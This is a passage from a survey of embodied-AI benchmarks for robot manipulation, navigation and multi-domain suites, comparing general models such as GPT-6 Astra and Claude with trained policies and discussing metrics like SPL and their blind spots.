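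Newer policies are nevertheless much more robust to changes in the scene or setup. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus for a policy that also predicts how the scene will change, 2.1 points above π0.5. The policy scores 96.2% when the arm starts in a different pose, the change that reduced π0 to 6.6%. Moved cameras and large rearrangements of the objects remain difficult. Training data also matters, because a policy may have been trained on the same kinds of change. For example, the public policies in *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) include a version of OpenVLA-OFT fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus.

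### GPT-6 Astra and the 2025 finding

In 2025, researchers mostly found that general models were poor at low-level manipulation. *ManipBench* (2025) tested models with multiple-choice questions about objects and precise movements, and found that they did better than chance but still relatively badly. Models were little better at actual control in mid-2026. Zhang and colleagues cite tests that Anthropic published in July, in which leading models made growing progress on parts of 40 LIBERO tasks but fully completed only 0 to 5.5% of them.

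Two months later, Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks without demonstrations. It succeeded in 22.48% of 2,100 episodes. The best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, DM0.5, had a success rate of 19.34%. The standard error of Astra's result is about 0.9 points, so its lead of 3.14 points is unlikely to be luck. The table compares their success rates by group, and its last column gives the highest rate among the nine best-placed trained policies.

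| Group | Typical task | Astra | DM0.5 | Highest trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | A familiar task, half the time with new lighting, backgrounds and clutter | 30.5% | 11.0% | 17.0% |
| Open | Pick up whichever object the instruction describes | 31.0% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Memory | Repeat the order in which another arm sorted some objects | 38.7% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| Long-horizon | Sort many objects into their places | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
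| Precision | Insert tubes into narrow holes | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |

Astra's overall lead depends on the open tasks, which are the ones without demonstrations. Averaged over the other four groups, DM0.5 leads by 23.7% to 20.4%. Whether Astra is better than the trained policies therefore depends on whether a robot should be able to do tasks nobody has shown it. That seems a fair thing to test in a general-purpose robot, but DM0.5's results on practised tasks are more relevant for a factory arm that repeats one operation.

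The differences on single tasks are even larger. Astra solved 40% of episodes that required completing an equation with the right block, and no trained policy solved any. But it never succeeded at inserting tubes, where the best trained policy reached 59%. It also never completed a Mahjong task that one trained policy completed 90% of the time, even though it chose the correct tile in at least one episode. In other failures, Astra missed a moving object on a conveyor belt and knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block. Such episodes suggest that it often picks the right target but fails in the movement, although they don't show how often each kind of error causes a failure.

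Astra seems less dependent on a familiar view than the LIBERO policies. Zhang and colleagues took eight layouts of a pick-up task that Astra had already solved and altered the camera images or the controls. Astra succeeded in all eight with the images upside down, in six with them mirrored, and in four with the coordinate axes reversed. When its movements missed their targets by about 10 centimetres on average, it still succeeded in three by repeatedly correcting itself. Astra had only one attempt per layout, and no trained policy took the same test, so this is only weak evidence of greater flexibility.

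The RoboDojo results qualify the 2025 finding. General models can now control an arm well enough to compete with trained policies, but so far the evidence comes from one model, Astra. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.88% with the same interface, and DeepSeek-Flash scored 1.92% in a smaller test, so the interface can't explain Astra's result. None of these studies tests a general model newer than Astra. Astra still fails more than three-quarters of the time, mostly on tasks that need precise, coordinated or fast movement.

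Astra's exact score also depends on the set-up. It varied with the type of command in the interface comparison described earlier, which used the same 42 tasks. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reports 26.92% with demonstrations in the prompt and ten attempts per task.

### Other robots and benchmarks

With the same kind of help, Astra scored 83.5% on LIBERO-Plus, close to the 83.9% officially reported for π0.5. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 two-arm tasks, Astra scored 76%, the highest in the comparison. The best trained policy scored 66.8%.

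The result was very different on RoboCasa GR1, which has 24 tabletop tasks for a humanoid robot with multi-fingered hands and uses the same simulation framework as RoboCasa365. Astra succeeded in 19% of episodes, π0.5 in 37%, and the best trained policy in 60.5%. The hands are a likely reason. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple two-jaw gripper has few movements to control and makes contact in a predictable way, whereas every extra finger joint adds to the choices the agent has to make. Training on the same hands gives a policy examples of which combinations of joint movements work.

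*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* introduced a narrower test, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose tasks have simple goals but require exact alignment and coordinated turning. Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded in 11.1% of attempts, which suggests that fingers aren't the only source of difficulty.

### Combining Astra with a trained policy

If GPT-6 Astra's main weakness is movement, a trained policy might help it control the robot. The Galbot Team tested this in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. The policy, π0.5, proposes the next 50 small movements. Astra then either lets the robot carry out up to the first 15 or substitutes a short correction of its own, and the cycle repeats.

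On ten custom tasks with multi-fingered hands, Astra alone averaged 16.6 out of 100, π0.5 alone averaged 44.2, and the two combined averaged 61.6, including partial credit. Astra changed only 12% of the steps, often after a missed grasp or a dropped object.

The combination also succeeded in 24 of 50 episodes across ten RoboDojo tasks, against 13 for Astra alone. π0.5's published results imply a success rate of about 16% on the same tasks. The team deliberately chose mostly tasks on which π0.5 was weak, so the improvement over π0.5 may be smaller on the full benchmark. The combination was much better than Astra alone at folding clothes and building a tower, but worse at sorting objects by category. It also used 45% fewer tokens, because the policy produced most of the movements.

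On RoboLab, a set of mostly simple pick-and-place tasks for one arm, Astra did slightly better alone than combined with π0.5. It succeeded in 49 of 50 episodes, compared with 46 for the combination and 18 for π0.5 alone. The version of π0.5 tested on RoboDojo had trained on that benchmark's tasks, but RoboLab supplies no training data for its tasks. In the combination on RoboLab, Astra had to review and correct proposals from a policy that usually failed, on tasks Astra could do without help.

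## What do navigation benchmarks ask of an agent?

In a navigation benchmark, the agent has to move through a building and stop in the right place, without handling any objects. The tasks differ mainly in what the agent knows about its destination.

In route following, the agent gets an instruction describing the path, such as out of the closet, across the bedroom and into the bathroom. Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-across-Room (RxR) test this in 3D scans of real buildings. In object search, or ObjectNav, the agent gets only a category, such as "television", and has to find one. Other benchmarks give the agent several goals to reach in order.

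| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Goals per episode | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | A route description in English | 1 | 1,839 |
| RxR-CE | A longer, more detailed route description in English, Hindi or Telugu | 1 | 11,006 |
| HM3D ObjectNav | An object category | 1 | 2,000 |
| GOAT-Bench | A category, a description or a photo for each object | 5 to 10 | 360, with 2,669 goals |
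| LHPR-VLN | A long task with many stages | Several | – |

The episode counts come from *Verify then Steer* (2026) for the first two benchmarks, *Beyond Episodic Recall* (2026) for HM3D and *CGFM-Nav* (2026) for GOAT-Bench.

Even the two route-following benchmarks differ in their routes and agents as well as their language. R2R's routes are shortest paths, while RxR's may not be. R2R-CE's agent has a radius of 10 centimetres and slides along any obstacle it touches. RxR-CE's agent has a radius of 18 centimetres and can't slide, so it gets stuck more easily, as *SC²-WM* (2026) points out.

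### From a fixed graph to continuous space

In the original R2R and RxR, each building was a network of fixed viewpoints with a panoramic photograph at each, and one action took the agent straight to a neighbouring viewpoint, with no walking in between. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions in this set-up: the agent has a map of which places connect, every short move succeeds, and the agent always has its exact location.

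VLN-CE (vision-and-language navigation in continuous environments) moves the task into the Habitat simulator, where the agent goes forward 0.25 metres at a time or turns by a fixed angle. Reaching a doorway three metres away, which used to take one action, now takes twelve forward moves plus any turns, and the agent can catch on the door frame.

Krantz and colleagues found "significantly lower absolute performance" in continuous space and suggested that the graph had inflated earlier scores. The gap was still large three years later, in 2023, when the trained policy ScaleVLN succeeded on about 80% of R2R routes with the graph but only 55% in continuous space.

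*Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of this difficulty remains for general models. Models followed the same 100 R2R-CE routes in two ways. In one, the model made the small moves itself, using a single forward-facing camera. In the other, trained software proposed nearby points and the model picked one, which is similar to choosing a neighbour on the graph.

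| Model | Success with small moves | Success with proposed points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83% | 81% |

The small Qwen model almost always failed when it had to control continuous movement, but succeeded almost half the time when software proposed points to move to. The strongest models gained nothing from the proposed points. The software also works from a panorama, so the weaker models' gains may come partly from the wider view.

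Perfect knowledge of position can matter just as much. In the 2019 PointNav challenge, the winner scored 0.948 out of 1 on SPL, a measure that combines success with path length. The 2020 version removed the position sensor, added noise to movement and sensing, and changed how collisions worked. Deitke and colleagues report that the winner's SPL that year was 0.21. A year later the winner scored 0.74, close to the 0.76 that an agent with perfect position data could reach, and the organisers retired the challenge as solved. These navigation tasks can differ more in difficulty than two household benchmarks do.

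### Success rate and SPL

In route following, an episode normally succeeds if the agent issues a stop command within three metres of the goal. The success rate treats a direct walk and a tour of the whole house alike. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) therefore proposed success weighted by path length, or SPL, as the main measure:

$$\text{SPL} = \frac{S_1 e_1 + S_2 e_2 + \dots + S_N e_N}{N}, \qquad e_i = \frac{d_i}{\max(d_i, t_i)}$$

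Here $N$ is the number of episodes, and $S_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The efficiency $e_i$ compares the shortest possible distance to the goal, $d_i$, with the distance the agent travelled, $t_i$. It can't go above 1, even if the agent stops slightly short of the goal. Suppose an agent attempts three episodes:

| Episode | Shortest path | Distance travelled | Success | Contribution |
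|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small detour | 8 m | 10 m | Yes | 0.80 |
| Searches three wrong rooms first | 6 m | 24 m | Yes | 0.25 |
| Stops in the wrong room | 12 m | 11 m | No | 0 |

The success rate is 67%, but SPL is $(0.80 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.35$. If the agent had taken the shortest path to the goal in the second episode, SPL would have been 0.60. Papers often multiply SPL by 100, so 0.35 appears as 35.

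Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, here $0.35/0.67 = 0.525$. This helps show whether a low SPL comes from frequent failures or from long detours.

A detour means different things in different tasks. In route following, the agent has directions, so walking much further than necessary usually means it got lost. In object search, the shortest path is the one an agent would take if it already knew where the object was, so even a sensible search of an unfamiliar house will usually be longer.

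### What SPL misses

SPL accounts for distance but not time. Pausing and turning on the spot don't lower the score, and the shortest path isn't always the fastest, as *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) points out. SPL also leaves out the time an agent spends thinking. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, Opus 5 took a median of 3.8 minutes per R2R-CE episode and Opus 5.5 took 66 seconds, but this difference doesn't affect SPL.

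Collisions don't lower SPL either, because an agent that pushes against a wall travels no distance. In one failed episode, Opus 5.5 was stuck at a doorway for more than 100 steps while the interface reported every forward move as carried out. The 2018 proposal for SPL suggested reporting contacts, time and energy separately.

SPL is also a poor measure of whether the agent followed the instruction. An RxR route may be deliberately indirect, so an agent that follows it exactly gets a lower SPL than one that takes a shortcut to the goal. Many papers also report normalised dynamic time warping (nDTW), which compares the agent's path with the intended one. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, found that about 9% of GPT-6 Astra's successful R2R-CE runs had an nDTW below 50%.

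SPL and the success rate also don't measure whether the agent detected that it had arrived. An agent that stops within three metres of the goal by chance still gets full credit for a success. Some evaluations don't even require the agent to stop. Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026), in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, report 26 successes in 50 episodes, but in eight of those successes the agent just happened to be near the goal when its steps ran out. In one of these it was 0.68 metres from the goal and still trying to move forward.

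The oracle success rate counts every episode in which the agent came close enough to the goal at any point. If it is much higher than the ordinary success rate, the agent often passes the goal without stopping there. In tests by Dai and colleagues, Astra at its highest reasoning setting had an oracle success rate of 83.7% and an ordinary success rate of 81.3%, so in most of its failures it never came near the goal. It still stopped voluntarily in nearly all of them, often after mistaking another fireplace or doorway for the one in the instruction. In object search, *AnyGoal* (2026) attributes 80.2% of its own system's failures in one GOAT-Bench setting to stopping at the wrong place.

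### GOAT-Bench and memory

In a GOAT-Bench episode, an agent might have to find a recliner chair, then the oven in a photograph, then "the white book on the coffee table in the living room" (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024). Any recliner satisfies the first goal, but the second requires the agent to match a particular oven by sight, and the third requires it to work out which book is described.

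The agent starts each search where the last one ended. If it remembers where it passed the oven while looking for the chair, it can go straight back. To succeed, it must stop within 0.25 metres of a suitable viewpoint, a stricter limit than R2R-CE's three metres.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *NavHarness*, tested how much memory contributes. Their system gives a general model a map that it builds as it moves, along with written records of earlier searches. With Claude Opus 5, they removed parts of this memory between goals:

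| What carries over to the next goal | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Map and search records | 81.5% |
| Map only | 71.8% |
| Search records only | 68.9% |
| Neither | 66.8% |

Memory therefore adds about 15 points, but the agent can still reach two-thirds of the goals without it, so a high score on individual goals is weak evidence of good memory. Keeping everything in one long conversation didn't help. Without the NavHarness tools, Opus 5 reached 54.9% of goals in a single conversation and 58.9% when it started afresh for each goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that old goals and images make it harder for the model to use the information it needs now.

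*RoboAtlas* (2026) reports its best result with GPT-6 Astra, which reached 83.7% of goals, compared with 24.9% for an early baseline. But Astra completed every goal in only 36.9% of episodes. If failures were independent, that figure would be about 27%, given an average of 7.4 goals per episode, so the failures seem to cluster in certain episodes.

### Recent results on single goals

In September 2026, the Galbot Team tested Astra on 50 episodes from each of four benchmarks, with one camera and no map. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* also reports results for LightNav-0, a released navigation policy, on the same episodes. The efficiency column is SPL divided by the success rate.

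| Benchmark | Astra success | Astra SPL | Astra efficiency when successful | LightNav-0 success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R-CE | 78% | 65.3 | 0.84 | 58% |
| RxR-CE (English) | 92% | 77.3 | 0.84 | 72% |
| HM3D ObjectNav | 82% | 43.7 | 0.53 | 66% |
| MP3D ObjectNav | 56% | 22.4 | 0.40 | 20% |

Astra followed routes fairly directly, but its successful searches were roughly twice as long as the shortest path on HM3D and two and a half times as long on MP3D, a similar benchmark that uses different scanned buildings. LightNav-0 also took indirect paths, with an efficiency of 0.57 on HM3D. *STEGNav* (2026) reports success rates of 64% and 69% on two versions of HM3D, with SPL below 30 on both, so its system took longer detours than Astra.

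Zhou and colleagues tested fourteen general models, none of them from Google, on 100 episodes per benchmark. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the models, one human tester per benchmark, and three trained policies.

| Agent | R2R-CE | RxR-CE | HM3D v2 | MP3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83 | 79 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82 | 74 | 88 | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 89 | 91 | 66 |
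| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75 | 83 | 89 | 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 42 | 65 | 46 |
| Human tester | 94 | 83 | 89 | 71 |
| Robostral Navigate (trained) | 77 | 75 | – | – |
| Qwen-RobotNav (trained) | 72 | 77 | 71 | 49 |
| VLingNav (trained) | – | – | 83 | 59 |

The trained policies' scores come from their own papers and cover the full test sets, so small differences between their scores and the general models' mean little. Trained policies remain competitive for their size and cost. The system in *Learning and Verifying Progress* (November 2026) reaches about 67% on R2R-CE with one camera and no extra navigation data.

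No general model leads on every benchmark. Astra does better on RxR-CE than on R2R-CE, while both Claude models do worse, although papers usually describe RxR-CE as harder because its routes are longer. RxR-CE's longer instructions also mention more landmarks, which may help Astra.

The set-up around a model can matter as much as the model. Fable 5.1's success rate on R2R-CE fell from 83% to 62% when a fixed workflow decided when to call it and how to use its answers. Giving Opus 5.5 optional proposed points and a mapping tool raised its rate from 82% to 88%. At medium reasoning effort, Astra reached 76% in the tests by Dai and colleagues but only 52% in *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, which used a fixed workflow on half of the same episodes. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* also allowed 100 steps per episode instead of 500, and 29 of its 50 episodes ran out of steps. A ten-metre route takes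 40 forward moves, and each right-angle turn takes six more, so the lower limit leaves few steps for correcting a mistake.

### Which tests still separate strong systems?

On HM3D ObjectNav, the leading general models match the human tester's success rate, and many of the remaining failures come from faults in the scoring. An agent fails if it finds a television that nobody labelled, or views a labelled sink from a side that the annotators didn't mark as acceptable. In 39 of Opus 5.5's 63 failures across three ObjectNav tests, the target was visible, according to a model-assisted review that no person checked.

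The success distance also changes the scores. On HM3D v2, the human tester succeeded in 89% of episodes with the one-metre limit that Zhou and colleagues and the Galbot Team used, but in only 55% with the original limit of 0.1 metres. The tester believed the true rate was over 95%. MP3D's low scores are misleading for the same reason, since the tester reached only 71% there. Agents can still improve their SPL on both benchmarks, though nobody knows how efficient a good search can be.

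RxR-CE separates weak models from strong ones, but Astra already scores higher than the human tester. The highest possible score may also be below 100%. *Compact Vision-Language Navigation in Continuous Environments via On-Policy Training and Route-Bearing Output* (2026) found that the agent couldn't physically reach the goal in 2.7% of the English episodes in the version of the simulator it used.

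R2R-CE leaves more room for improvement, with Fable 5.1 scoring 11 points below the human tester, but its usual 100-episode subset is too small to rank the leading models. In six runs by Dai and colleagues, Astra succeeded on 62 of those episodes every time and failed on eight every time, so its results varied on only 30. Raising Astra's reasoning effort increased its average from 75.7% to 81.3%, which almost closed the gap with Fable 5.1.

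Strong systems differ most on tests that require completing a whole series of goals. On GOAT-Bench, Astra and Opus 5 differ by two points on individual goals but by eight on complete episodes (36.9% and 28.6%). The pattern is similar on IR2R-CE, which strings R2R-CE routes into tours of one building. With NavHarness, Astra completes 85.9% of the routes but only 27.8% of the tours. HM3D-MFMON scores ordered sequences of three goals in buildings with several floors, and 288 of its 927 episodes require the agent to change floors.

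LHPR-VLN, where the agent must track subgoals over many stages, is also far from solved. Of the twelve settings in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra had its lowest success rates on LHPR-VLN and BEHAVIOR, even after studying demonstrations.

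## What do multi-domain suites show that single-domain benchmarks cannot?

Multi-domain suites combine either different kinds of physical task, as EmbodiedBench and EmbodiedEval do, or household tasks with games and computer work, as AgentBench and VisualAgentBench do. Only suites of physical tasks can show whether a model that plans chores well can also steer a robot.

### How much of AgentBench and VisualAgentBench is embodied?

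Very little of *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is embodied. Its eight environments contain 1,091 test tasks, such as querying databases, using a Linux terminal and shopping online. The only household tasks are 50 from ALFWorld, or 4.6% of the tasks, which Liu and colleagues class as a game. But the benchmark weights each environment by the inverse of the models' average score there, so a model with average results everywhere gets an eighth of its overall score from household tasks. All eight environments, including ALFWorld, are text-only, so no part of the score depends on visual perception.

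*VisualAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) added images. Of its 746 test tasks, 181 (24%) are household tasks in OmniGibson and 116 are in the game Minecraft. If Minecraft counts as embodied, the embodied share is 40%. The rest involve phone apps, websites and correcting the layout of web pages. The embodied tasks use high-level actions such as "grasp" and "put_inside", so they don't test motor control. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the models.

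| Model | Household | Minecraft | Phone apps | Websites | Page layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4 | 55.2 | 31.9 | 18.2 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.3 | 56.0 | 31.1 | 7.2 | 15.8 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.2 | 30.2 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 20.5 |

A model's average score across domains is a poor guide to its household ability. GPT-4o mini had the highest website score of any model tested, but less than a third of GPT-4o's household score. The average may help someone who wants one model for many kinds of work, but the household score alone is more useful to anyone interested in robots.

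### What EmbodiedBench contains

EmbodiedBench has 1,128 test tasks in four environments.

| | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical task | Put washed lettuce in the fridge | Move a pear to the sofa | Go to the laptop | Put the star in the silver container |
| Test tasks | 300 | 300 | 300 | 228 |
| Step limit | 30 | 30 | 20 | 15 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 7 or 10 | 10 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
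| Missing ability subset | None | None | Spatial awareness | Long horizon |

Yang and colleagues divide the tasks into six subsets, each meant to test one ability. In EB-ALFRED they look like this:

- Base: put washed lettuce in the refrigerator.
- Common sense: put a washed leafy green vegetable somewhere that will keep it fresh for several days.
- Complex instruction: put the lettuce away, with added remarks about freshness and recipes.
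- Spatial awareness: put two spray bottles in the cabinet under the sink.
- Visual appearance: put a knife in a blue container onto the black table in the corner.
- Long horizon: complete a chore that takes more than 15 steps, such as slicing an apple, heating a slice and putting it on the table.

The same label can mean different things in different environments. In EB-Navigation, "long horizon" means the target starts out of view, so the agent has to look for it, while in EB-Habitat it means moving several objects.

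Many tasks are also variations on one another. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to rewrite EB-Navigation's 60 base instructions for the common-sense and complex-instruction subsets. In EB-Manipulation, they derived three of the five subsets from the 48 base tasks. The 228 manipulation tasks therefore come from about 96 underlying ones, so the success rates are less certain than they would be with 228 unrelated tasks.

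The repetition does make it easier to isolate the effect of wording. In EB-Navigation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the target in 40 of the 60 base tasks, 31 of the common-sense tasks and 25 of the complex-instruction tasks. GPT-4o reached it in 33, 36 and 35. Indirect or cluttered instructions therefore seem to have hurt Claude but not GPT-4o.

Every model uses the same agent pipeline as Claude in the tomato episode, and the model's output determines how many commands each call issues. In EB-Manipulation, GPT-4o averaged 12.9 actions per episode from 2.6 calls, or about five arm movements per image.

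### The 2025 results

The first version of the study covered 19 models. When Yang and colleagues published the final paper later in 2025, the number had grown to 24, but the best manipulation score was the same. These are some of the original success rates, in percent:

| Model | EB-ALFRED | EB-Habitat | EB-Navigation | EB-Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0 | 68.0 | 44.7 | 25.4 |
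| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 59.0 | 57.7 | 28.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.3 | 56.3 | 24.3 | 21.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.3 | 39.3 | 41.7 | 9.6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B-MPO (open) | 40.0 | 52.3 | 47.0 | 21.9 |

The ranking of models changes with the domain, so a household score can be a poor guide to choosing a model for navigation. Claude led GPT-4o by eight or nine points in the household environments but trailed it by 13 points in navigation. Gemini 1.5 Pro came second in EB-ALFRED, but in navigation it scored far below Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same family.

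Separate benchmarks could reveal the same pattern, but they usually use different prompts and agent designs, either of which might explain it. A shared pipeline makes those explanations less likely. The set-up can matter a great deal. In VisualAgentBench's household tasks, GPT-4o was 17 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but in EB-ALFRED Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead. The two studies used different versions of both models as well as different tasks and prompts, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

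Which ability is hardest depends on both the model and the environment. Yang and colleagues conclude that long-horizon planning is consistently the hardest, but their results support this only for some models. In EB-Navigation, Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 63% of base tasks but only 13% of long-horizon tasks, so it could approach a visible object but rarely find a hidden one. GPT-4o scored 55% on both. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did worst on spatial awareness, scoring 36% to 38%, compared with 52% to 64% on long-horizon tasks.

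### What happens without images?

Yang and colleagues also ran GPT-4o with the images removed from its prompt. The last two columns give its results on the subset that refers to objects by their appearance.

| Environment | All tasks, with images | All tasks, without | Visual appearance, with images | Visual appearance, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% | 46% | 52% |
| EB-Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% | 68% | 74% |
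| EB-Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% | 60.0% | 16.7% |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 19.4% |

GPT-4o needed images for navigation and failed every long-horizon navigation task without them. Removing the images made almost no difference overall in the two household environments.

The high-level interface probably explains this. With "find" commands and text feedback, an agent in EB-ALFRED can heat a potato without recognising a potato or a microwave in an image.

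In the visual appearance tasks, the list of commands can even reveal which objects the instruction describes. One EB-Habitat instruction describes a small red object with a green top and a large gray piece of furniture with a backrest. The commands include picking up a strawberry and going to a sofa, so general knowledge is enough to guess both objects.

For GPT-4o, then, the household scores mostly measured how well it understood instructions and ordered steps. A "yes" under "Multimodal" in a comparison table means only that the agent receives images, which it may not need. Removing text lowered scores more than removing images did. On EB-ALFRED's base tasks, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 64% to about 40% without worked examples, and by 10 points without feedback from the simulator.

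The one exception in the household results is EB-Habitat's long-horizon tasks, where GPT-4o's score fell from 64% to 36% without images. These tasks require the agent to search furniture for several objects, and seeing what is on a table may keep it from trying to pick up things that aren't there.

The test also covered only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Neither model needed images for most household tasks, but a model with better vision might still benefit from them.

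### How much help does the agent get in EB-Manipulation?

In EB-Manipulation, an arm moves, stacks, sorts or wipes things on a table. Software draws a numbered box around each object in the image, and the prompt gives each object's position in the same coordinates as the arm commands. In one worked example, a green star is at [50, 42, 17], and the command to grasp it begins with those three numbers. The agent has to work out which numbered object is the star and choose the gripper's angle, but it can copy the position from the prompt. The simulator then plans the arm's path.

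Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success rate on the base tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 37.5% to 29.2%. With 48 base tasks, that is six more failures for GPT-4o and four more for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both models did worse, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The boxes lowered scores in navigation, possibly because they hid parts of the image the agent needed to find a path. Yang and colleagues therefore used them only in EB-Manipulation. Images from a second camera generally made results worse, but adding images to the worked examples raised Claude's success rate in manipulation by 16.7 points.

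Yang and colleagues then classified 110 of GPT-4o's failures, ten from each subset of EB-ALFRED and EB-Manipulation. In EB-ALFRED, 55% of the errors were in planning, such as missing steps or invalid actions, 41% were in reasoning and only 4% were in perception. The low share of perception errors fits the results without images. In EB-Manipulation, 33% of the errors were in perception, mostly because the model misidentified objects despite the boxes. Another 44% were classed as planning errors, but these include imprecise gripper positions and angles, which are at least as much movement errors as planning errors.

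### Can scores from the four environments be compared?

The scores can't show how much harder one domain is than another, because the environments differ in their tasks, actions, step limits and the help they provide. For example, EB-Navigation's prompt includes advice on strategy, such as when to turn.

The low manipulation scores are more informative, because the agent usually fails even when given object positions and automatic path planning. Its scores would probably be lower without that help. But the 15-step limit may also cause some failures, and it's hard to know what score is achievable without results from human testers.

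Comparing models within one environment is safer, since all the models get the same help. Comparing how their rankings change between environments is also safer, as when Claude leads GPT-4o in household tasks but trails it in navigation.

### EmbodiedEval's human baseline

*EmbodiedEval* (Cheng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) has 328 tasks in 125 scenes, including shops, offices and gyms as well as homes. People who were new to the tasks completed 97% of them using the same images and commands as the models. GPT-4o, the best of 19 models, completed 25%.

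| Category | Tasks | Humans | GPT-4o | Random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about objects and scenes | 95 | 99% | 36% | 12% |
| Questions about size, distance and layout | 52 | 92% | 33% | 8% |
| Navigation | 58 | 97% | 31% | 3% |
| Handling objects | 89 | 98% | 10% | 0% |
| Interacting with people | 34 | 100% | 12% | 3% |

The human results rule out impossible tasks or unusable controls as the main reason for the models' low scores. The tasks aren't especially long either, since expert demonstrations average 11 steps and the limit is 24.

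Nearly half of the tasks end with a multiple-choice question, which the agent may have to explore to answer, such as which of two rooms has more seats. The tasks with people include handing someone an object and working out what a person is pointing at, which EmbodiedBench doesn't cover. There are only 34 of these tasks, so GPT-4o's 12% success rate means it completed four.

The size of the space can matter more than the action level. GPT-4o scored 31% on navigation in EmbodiedEval, where the agent uses high-level actions to move between fixed points on a navigation graph, and 57.7% in EB-Navigation, where it moves in small steps. EmbodiedEval's routes can pass through several rooms, whereas EB-Navigation takes place in single rooms, usually with the target in view at the start.

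The results for handling objects also support the interpretation of the test without images. EmbodiedEval has no "find" command, so the agent has to get close to an object and have it in view before picking it up. In the interaction tasks, 40% of GPT-4o's actions were attempts to handle objects or interact with people, and under 10% of those attempts succeeded. Humans made such attempts in 19% of their actions and succeeded in 97% of them. Cheng and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failures partly to poor judgement of when an interaction is possible, which EB-ALFRED's agent can often leave to the software. The two benchmarks also differ in scenes and prompts, so the missing command can't explain the whole gap between 10% in EmbodiedEval and 56.3% in EB-ALFRED.

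### Newer navigation and manipulation scores

*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on EmbodiedBench, first alone and then with a system that revises its own instructions, notes and skills after failures. The models' weights stay the same. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | EB-Navigation, alone | EB-Navigation, with RoboFoundry | EB-Manipulation, alone | EB-Manipulation, with RoboFoundry |
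|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.0 | 80.2 | 48.0 | 54.9 |
| GLM5.3-Flash | 71.0 | 72.7 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.3 | 71.9 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.7 | 72.0 | 32.1 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.3 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 42.8 |

Astra scores about 19 points higher than GPT-4o in both environments. Manipulation is still its weakest domain, and it scores higher on EB-ALFRED (87.3%) and EB-Habitat (75.3%). The ranking of the newer models also changes by domain. Without RoboFoundry, GPT-5.5 beats GLM5.3-Flash in both household environments but trails it by 16 points in navigation and 12 in manipulation.

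Using the same pipeline for every model can hide what some of them are able to do. GPT-5.5 scores no higher than GPT-4o in navigation without RoboFoundry, but gains 17 points with it. Some of RoboFoundry's revisions show what was limiting GPT-5.5. In EB-Habitat, the original prompt allows plans of up to 20 actions, which RoboFoundry cut to one or two before the model looks again. In EB-Manipulation, GPT-5.5 failed to put a star into a shape sorter because it let go above the opening. It succeeded after a new rule was added to keep hold of the object while lowering it into the hole.

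RoboFoundry's scores aren't equivalent to a fixed agent's, because the system learns during the scored episodes and can use earlier results in later tasks. That learning may help more in EmbodiedBench than in most suites, because so many of its tasks are rewordings of others.

Step limits can also make newer scores hard to compare. *Look Before You Move* (2026) uses EmbodiedBench's navigation tasks with a limit of 10 steps instead of 20. GPT-4o averaged 15.5 steps in the original tests.

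## Can a benchmark tell whether perception, planning or execution failed?

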